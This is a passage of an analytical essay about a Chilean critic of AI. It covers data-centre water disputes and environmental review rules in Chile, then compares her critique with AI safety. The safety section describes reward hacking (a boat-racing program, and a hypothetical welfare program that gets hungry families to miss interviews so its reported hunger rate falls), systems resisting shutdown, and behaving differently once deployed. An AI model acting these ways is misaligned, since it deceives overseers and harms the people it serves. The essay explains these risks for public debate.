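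AI accounts for only a small part of this demand. Electric cars take most of the world's lithium, and buildings and power grids use far more copper than data centres do. Limiting how much brine and fresh water the mines may pump would do more to protect the Atacama wetlands than using less AI. Peña is more convincing when she says that talk of a "cloud" makes people forget that digital technology uses materials.

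### Google's wells in Cerrillos

Peña's institute, the Instituto Latinoamericano de Terraformación, has concentrated on data centres, the part of the chain that most directly affects people in cities. In April 2025 it published a set of urgent questions for people who learn that a data centre is coming to their community. In December it presented DataCenterBoom!, a repository about the spread of data centres, subtitled "when the cloud settles in our territory".

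Peña wants governments as well as companies to answer for these projects. LatinAmerican Post reported that she told the news agency EFE that a data centre needs only cheap energy, water and land to keep its costs down, and that Latin American governments "offer some of the world's richest incentives" to big technology companies.

The best-known dispute in Chile is over Google's plan for a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality in south-west Santiago. Zuñiga Barroso (2024) reconstructs the case in a law thesis, *Impacto ambiental de la industria digital data center*. Google's Chilean company had bought existing water rights and had permission to take up to 228 litres a second from three deep wells, mainly to cool its servers. It planned to use 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day if the pumps ran continuously.

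The wells would draw on the Santiago Central Aquifer, where the authorities had restricted new water rights since 2005. Residents pointed to an estimate that the water table within 10 km would fall by 18 metres over 30 years. They asked for a public consultation, but the Environmental Assessment Service refused in September 2019 because the residents had missed the deadline. The national water authority warned that Google's groundwater study was deficient and that pumping would lower the water level in other people's wells. It asked for monthly monitoring, and the regional commission approved the project in February 2020.

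Only one of the 342 people who had signed the residents' request, a woman, stayed in the legal challenge to the end. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit because officials lacked the information to rule out significant harm, though the court did not find that Google would drain the aquifer. It told officials to reopen the review, consider the effects of climate change on the aquifer and take into account that Google might change its cooling system. In September 2024 Google announced that it would drop the water-cooled design and restart the permit process with air cooling.

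The Cerrillos case supports Peña's view that local people can identify a harm that officials have not properly examined. It also shows that a company can avoid much of that harm by changing the design. But there was a permit for the residents to challenge only because the project had gone through an environmental review.

### What Chile's new rule lets through

Chilean law lists the types of project that need an environmental review before construction. Data centres are not on the list, but they usually came under review because their backup generators needed large diesel tanks. A developer had to apply for review if it planned to store 80 tonnes or more of flammable substances, and officials could then examine the whole project, including its water use. SEA (2024) relied on this rule to review a data centre with 16 generators.

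The government raised the threshold to 1,000 tonnes in a decree published on 21 January 2026, the Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Aprueba modificación al Decreto Supremo Nº 40, de 2012* (2026). The decree also narrowed the rule on power lines, so a line above 23 kilovolts now counts only if it is also longer than 2 km. The law firm Guerrero told clients in *Modificación al Reglamento del SEIA* (2026) that the power-line change favoured data centres. Peña describes what is happening in Chile as deregulation.

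Zuñiga Barroso's figures on 22 projects in the Santiago region allow an estimate of the effect. All but one planned to store more fuel than the old limit of 80 tonnes, but only a campus in Lampa, with 84 generators and 1,883 tonnes, would reach the new limit of 1,000 tonnes. This count corrects an entry that appears to swap kilograms and litres. Fourteen projects had entered the review solely because of their fuel and planned to store less than 1,000 tonnes. A newer project, Ascenty's Data Hall Quilicura, also falls between the two limits, with 765 tonnes of diesel according to SEA (2025).

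Some of these projects might still need a review for another reason. SEA published a guide to data centres the day before the decree appeared. Carey's *SEA publishes new evaluation criterion applicable to data center projects* (2026) lists backup generators above 3 megawatts as a condition that could require a review. Ascenty's 30 generators together far exceed that. JDF's *New SEA Guideline* (2026) says more cautiously that this condition "could" apply, depending on the design. The higher fuel threshold will make little difference to large data centres if SEA applies this condition strictly, but many may avoid the review if it does not. Neither law firm mentions a condition based on water use.

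The government says it wants to focus on projects with significant impacts without weakening environmental protection, according to Strategic Energy's *Chile overhauls environmental impact assessment rules to fast-track projects* (2026). That aim is reasonable, since a diesel tank is an odd reason to examine a building's water use. The justification for the new figure of 1,000 tonnes is weaker. According to government slides in El Ciudadano's *Reforma RSEIA* (2025), the figure matches a health ministry decree on hazardous substances, but Zuñiga Barroso points out that the decree expressly excludes fuels. The electricity and fuels regulator checks that diesel tanks are sound but has no power to judge their environmental impact.

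Google's original Cerrillos project might have avoided review under the new rules. It was reviewed because of its high-voltage connection and, secondarily, its 872 tonnes of fuel. That much fuel would no longer trigger a review, and the line to a nearby substation would do so only if it were longer than 2 km.

Power lines were also at issue more recently, when residents opposed an Amazon data centre in Santiago because of the line they said it would need. Cortes and Fernandez reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the authorities let the project go ahead and said any plans for a line should be assessed separately. A line of 2 km or less would now fall outside the power-line rule. Amazon said it had met the environmental requirements and aimed to use minimal energy and water.

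### How much energy and water?

Chile has 33 data centres and another 34 awaiting approval, according to official counts reported in LatinAmerican Post. Their capacity has grown fivefold in ten years, to about 198 megawatts. The IDB's *Tiene Latinoamérica y el Caribe la energía suficiente* put their consumption at 0.9% of Chile's electricity demand, though the share may have risen since. Even if it doubled, data centres would use only a small part of the country's electricity, but they could still strain the grid around Santiago, where most of them are.

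These figures cover every kind of computing, and none of the Chilean totals separates out AI, so Chile's existing data-centre consumption should not all be attributed to AI. UNDP's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground* notes that the same buildings host websites, email, video and bank transactions. AI is, however, a major reason why demand for data centres is expected to grow. UNDP reports forecasts that world demand will rise by 19 to 22% a year until 2030.

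Water use can have a serious local effect even when its national effect is slight. The 14.6 million litres a day planned for Cerrillos would supply about 86,000 people, assuming household use of 170 litres per person per day. That is less than half a percent of Chile's population, but all of the water would have come from one stressed aquifer.

Cerrillos was also exceptional because the planned pumping almost equalled the combined maximum daily demand declared for 19 other projects in Zuñiga Barroso's table. Google declared 4.38 million litres a day for its earlier project in Quilicura, while Ascenty declared 333 litres a day for one of its projects. Much of the difference comes from cooling technology, so not all data centres use a lot of water.

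Peña's broader claim about water is only partly right. In Cornejo Silva's summary of her book, she says companies report only the water their workers use for food and hygiene, and leave out the much larger amount used to generate their electricity. But Google declared about 21,000 litres a day for each permanent worker in Quilicura, far more than they would need for food and hygiene. Leaving out the water used for electricity is a real gap, but its size depends on the source of the electricity, because solar panels and wind turbines use very little water.

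Chile's government makes renewable power central to its case for data centers. The *National Data Centers Plan*, which the science ministry (MinCiencia) drew up under President Gabriel Boric, presents the country as a future hub for the industry that will respect natural resources. The ministry expects renewables to supply at least 80% of electricity by 2030 and tells investors that more than 7,300 megawatts of new projects are under construction or in testing. According to AVI Latinoamérica's *Chile presented its national datacenter plan*, Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, spoke of more than US$4 billion in planned investment and said that the industry itself used technology to reduce its carbon emissions and water footprint.

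Peña had questioned this kind of answer in the GISWatch essay. She cites the degrowth argument that new energy sources tend to add to old ones, as oil did to coal, so building solar farms does not guarantee that fossil-fuel plants will close. Solar farms and batteries also need copper and lithium, whose extraction she discusses as "green extractivism". Air cooling spares the aquifer, but it generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather.

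The companies' economic promises are harder to check. Microsoft expects its new group of data centres in Santiago to generate US$35.3 billion over four years for itself, its partners and its customers, with about US$3.3 billion of that invested directly in Chile. It also predicts about 81,000 jobs between 2025 and 2029, as IPS reports. Most of those jobs would have to be outside the data centres, because the 22 projects in Zuñiga Barroso's table planned between zero and 208 permanent workers each. Some wider gains may well be real, since cheaper and faster computing helps other businesses, but they will be spread across the economy, while the wells and generators are in a few municipalities.

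## How does her critique differ from AI safety?

Peña has written much about AI that harms people while doing what its owners want, and very little about AI that its owners cannot control. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including those that people can no longer control. A central part of this work is alignment, or making a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

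### What Peña has said

In their Feminist Internet Research Network report, Peña and Varon criticize published AI principles in detail, as part of a debate about ethics and fairness. Their criticism covers safety only because "safety and security" is one of the eight themes those principles converge on. Before considering any of these themes, Peña and Varon would ask, "Should it even be developed or deployed at all?"

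They also distrust human control, another of the eight themes. Because Chile's child-risk score might be less accurate for richer families, its developers advised frontline staff to take extra care when it flagged one. Peña and Varon reply that staff must then make up for the software's errors, which gives the machine "some impunity to continue working". This warning is also useful to safety researchers, who often treat human oversight as a protection.

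Her remarks on threats to humanity are much briefer and come from her May 2023 interview with Mussa, where she began with the climate. Peña said that stories about the end of the world are defeatist and depoliticise people, which serves those in power. Technological "heroes" then promise to save everyone with a new invention. Her examples were Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, with their plans to go into space and move polluting companies there. She also called the apocalypse a marketing narrative, because it lets AI's creators say they are thinking of humanity. When Mussa remarked that people describe AI as either a marvel or a threat to humanity, Peña answered that they forget it has an owner and an ideology.

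None of this shows whether an AI system could escape control, because a company can profit from fear of a real danger, as burglar alarm companies do.

Peña does not appear to have discussed alignment at length in print since then. In her forecast for 2025, *Artificial Intelligence will Clash with Environmental Justice*, she names risks to democracy, human rights and the environment, and the "potential catastrophes" she mentions are shortages of electricity and fresh water and a growing mass of electronic waste. Her institute published a civil-society declaration for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds* (2025). Only organisations signed it, including the institute and Coding Rights. Its 15 demands cover energy, water, supply chains, participation and disclosure, but not the risk of losing control of AI. Readers therefore have to infer her answer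 to the safety case from her work on government systems and data centres.

### The safety case

Developers usually train a system by rewarding it for a measurable result that stands in for what they want. As the system gets better at raising its score, it becomes more likely to do so in a way they did not foresee and would not accept. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and scored well without finishing the race.

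That program could not do damage outside its game. Safety researchers worry about systems that can plan over long periods and act through other computers. Such a system can achieve almost any aim better if it keeps running than if staff switch it off, so training may favour behaviour that avoids correction even though nobody asked for it. Tests may not reveal the problem if the system behaves differently once it is in use. If such a system ran weapons or essential infrastructure, people might be unable to reverse the mistake.

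This argument applies no matter who owns the system, because a public university or a feminist cooperative could choose a bad measure just as a technology company could.

Specialists disagree about how much priority this danger deserves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which is close to Peña's own concern, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

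The word "alignment" also obscures a disagreement about whose interests AI should serve. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), defines it as ensuring that systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". Peña would presumably ask which humans. A ministry and the families it scores can have opposed interests, so a system can be aligned with one and work against the other. Some of the experts would sympathise, including one who called it a misconception that catastrophic risk "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society".

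The main differences, with Peña's side partly inferred, are these:

| | Peña's critique | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mostly poor women and children, and people living near mines and data centres | Potentially everyone, including people who never use AI |
| What causes the harm | Unequal power over what gets built and for whom | Systems with aims nobody intended, or people misusing powerful systems |
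| What counts as evidence | Contracts, official replies, case studies and the accounts of those affected | Tests, incidents and reasoning about systems more capable than today's |
| What the remedy is | Public debate, collective consent and refusal | Better training, testing and monitoring, and limits on development |

### Two versions of a welfare program

Suppose a ministry can afford food aid for only 8,000 of the 20,000 families who qualify. It orders a program that accurately ranks them by how likely they are to go hungry. The program is aligned in the sense that it does what its user intends. Peña would ask why 12,000 families who qualify get nothing, who decided that, and whether any of the families agreed to be ranked. These are the right questions, because an even more accurate program would leave just as many families without help. The ministry could reply that somebody has to choose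 while money is short, and that an accurate ranking is fairer than a queue. Peña's critique is a good answer to the people who set the budget, but it offers little to the official who has to divide it.

Now suppose the ministry also lets the program schedule interviews with the 8,000 families after six months, and rewards it for reducing the share who report going hungry. Of these families, 2,000, or 25%, are hungry. Families who miss the interview drop out of the figures, so the program begins to offer the hungriest families appointments during their working hours. If 1,500 of the hungry families don't come, only 500 of the remaining 6,500 report hunger, and the reported rate falls to about 8%. Nobody at the ministry wanted this, and the minister may well announce the lower rate as a success.

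Safety methods are designed for this kind of fault. Staff could test the program on simulated families, compare its figures with a separate survey and keep the power to stop it. Asking who owns the program or profits from it would not reveal the fault, which could arise just as easily in one the families had commissioned themselves. But Peña's demand for participation might reveal it, since families would notice the impossible appointments long before the ministry noticed anything odd in its statistics. Participation would be less useful against a fault that nobody encounters in daily life, such as a hidden tendency to resist being switched off. Even after staff repair the program, 12,000 families still get no food aid.

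### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Peña's claim that apocalyptic stories serve the industry resembles the more common criticism that they distract people from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that demand.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much impact they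 would have.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The only real sign that they distracted people from those harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in that experiment also thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

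This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run. But participants can rate both dangers highly, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

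Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the industry distracted European regulators with talk of extinction. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning signed by AI executives, then praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his argument but does not prove it, because companies lobby against expensive rules whatever the public is worried about. Critics also blame talk of extinction for the boom in AI investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made more people afraid.

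Kayser-Bril offers better support for Peña's suspicion about motives. Executives including Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them followed it.

Her claim that apocalyptic stories depoliticise people also has some support. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found extinction the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. Data centres therefore seem much better than extinction as a subject for getting people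 involved in politics.

But a low score means that extinction moved people less than other harms did, not that it made them passive. Campaigners have had some political success with warnings about extinction. The forum essay credits ControlAI, a team of three, with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion on the subject at Harvard, 96% of survey respondents agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, with a median risk estimate of 50% before the event, which rose to 70% afterwards. Agreeing with a survey statement also doesn't commit anyone to act, but the respondents do not seem to have given up.

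### Where the approaches agree and conflict

Both approaches favour checking a system before anyone uses it and make the developer responsible for showing that it is acceptable. Peña and Varon warn that governments find automated systems hard to remove after adopting them, which is a small-scale version of the safety argument about irreversible mistakes. Both approaches also leave open the option of not building a system at all. The forum essay reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI.

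The Paris declaration is a practical example of common ground. In it, Green Screen Coalition and its partners call for moratoria or caps on the energy demand of data centres. The signatories include the Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about threats to human survival. A tight enough cap would save electricity and restrict the training of the largest models. But the alliance might not last if the technology changed, because a data centre that ran on new solar power and used no scarce water would meet many of the declaration's demands and could still train a dangerous model.

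The two conflict more directly over openness. Peña and Varon want far more than an AI system's code to be "in the open". Many safety researchers want to restrict access to models that could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, which leaves a few companies in control of those models, the outcome Peña fears. The conflict is mostly avoidable for welfare software, because a ministry can publish its contracts, audits and error rates without helping anyone do either. It is much harder to avoid for powerful general-purpose models.

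Another difference is whose problems come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves attention, but objects to ranking it highest and repeats a charge that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The charge is fair against a government that funds research on future AI but ignores the families its current software misjudges. But a global catastrophe would kill Latin Americans too, so the charge is less convincing as a reason for them to leave existential risk to others.

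Peña's preferred remedy is a community's right to refuse a technology. This right lets a municipality turn down a risk score or a data centre, but it offers little protection from a model that a company trains in California and that acts over the internet. The governments best placed to regulate that company answer to voters elsewhere.
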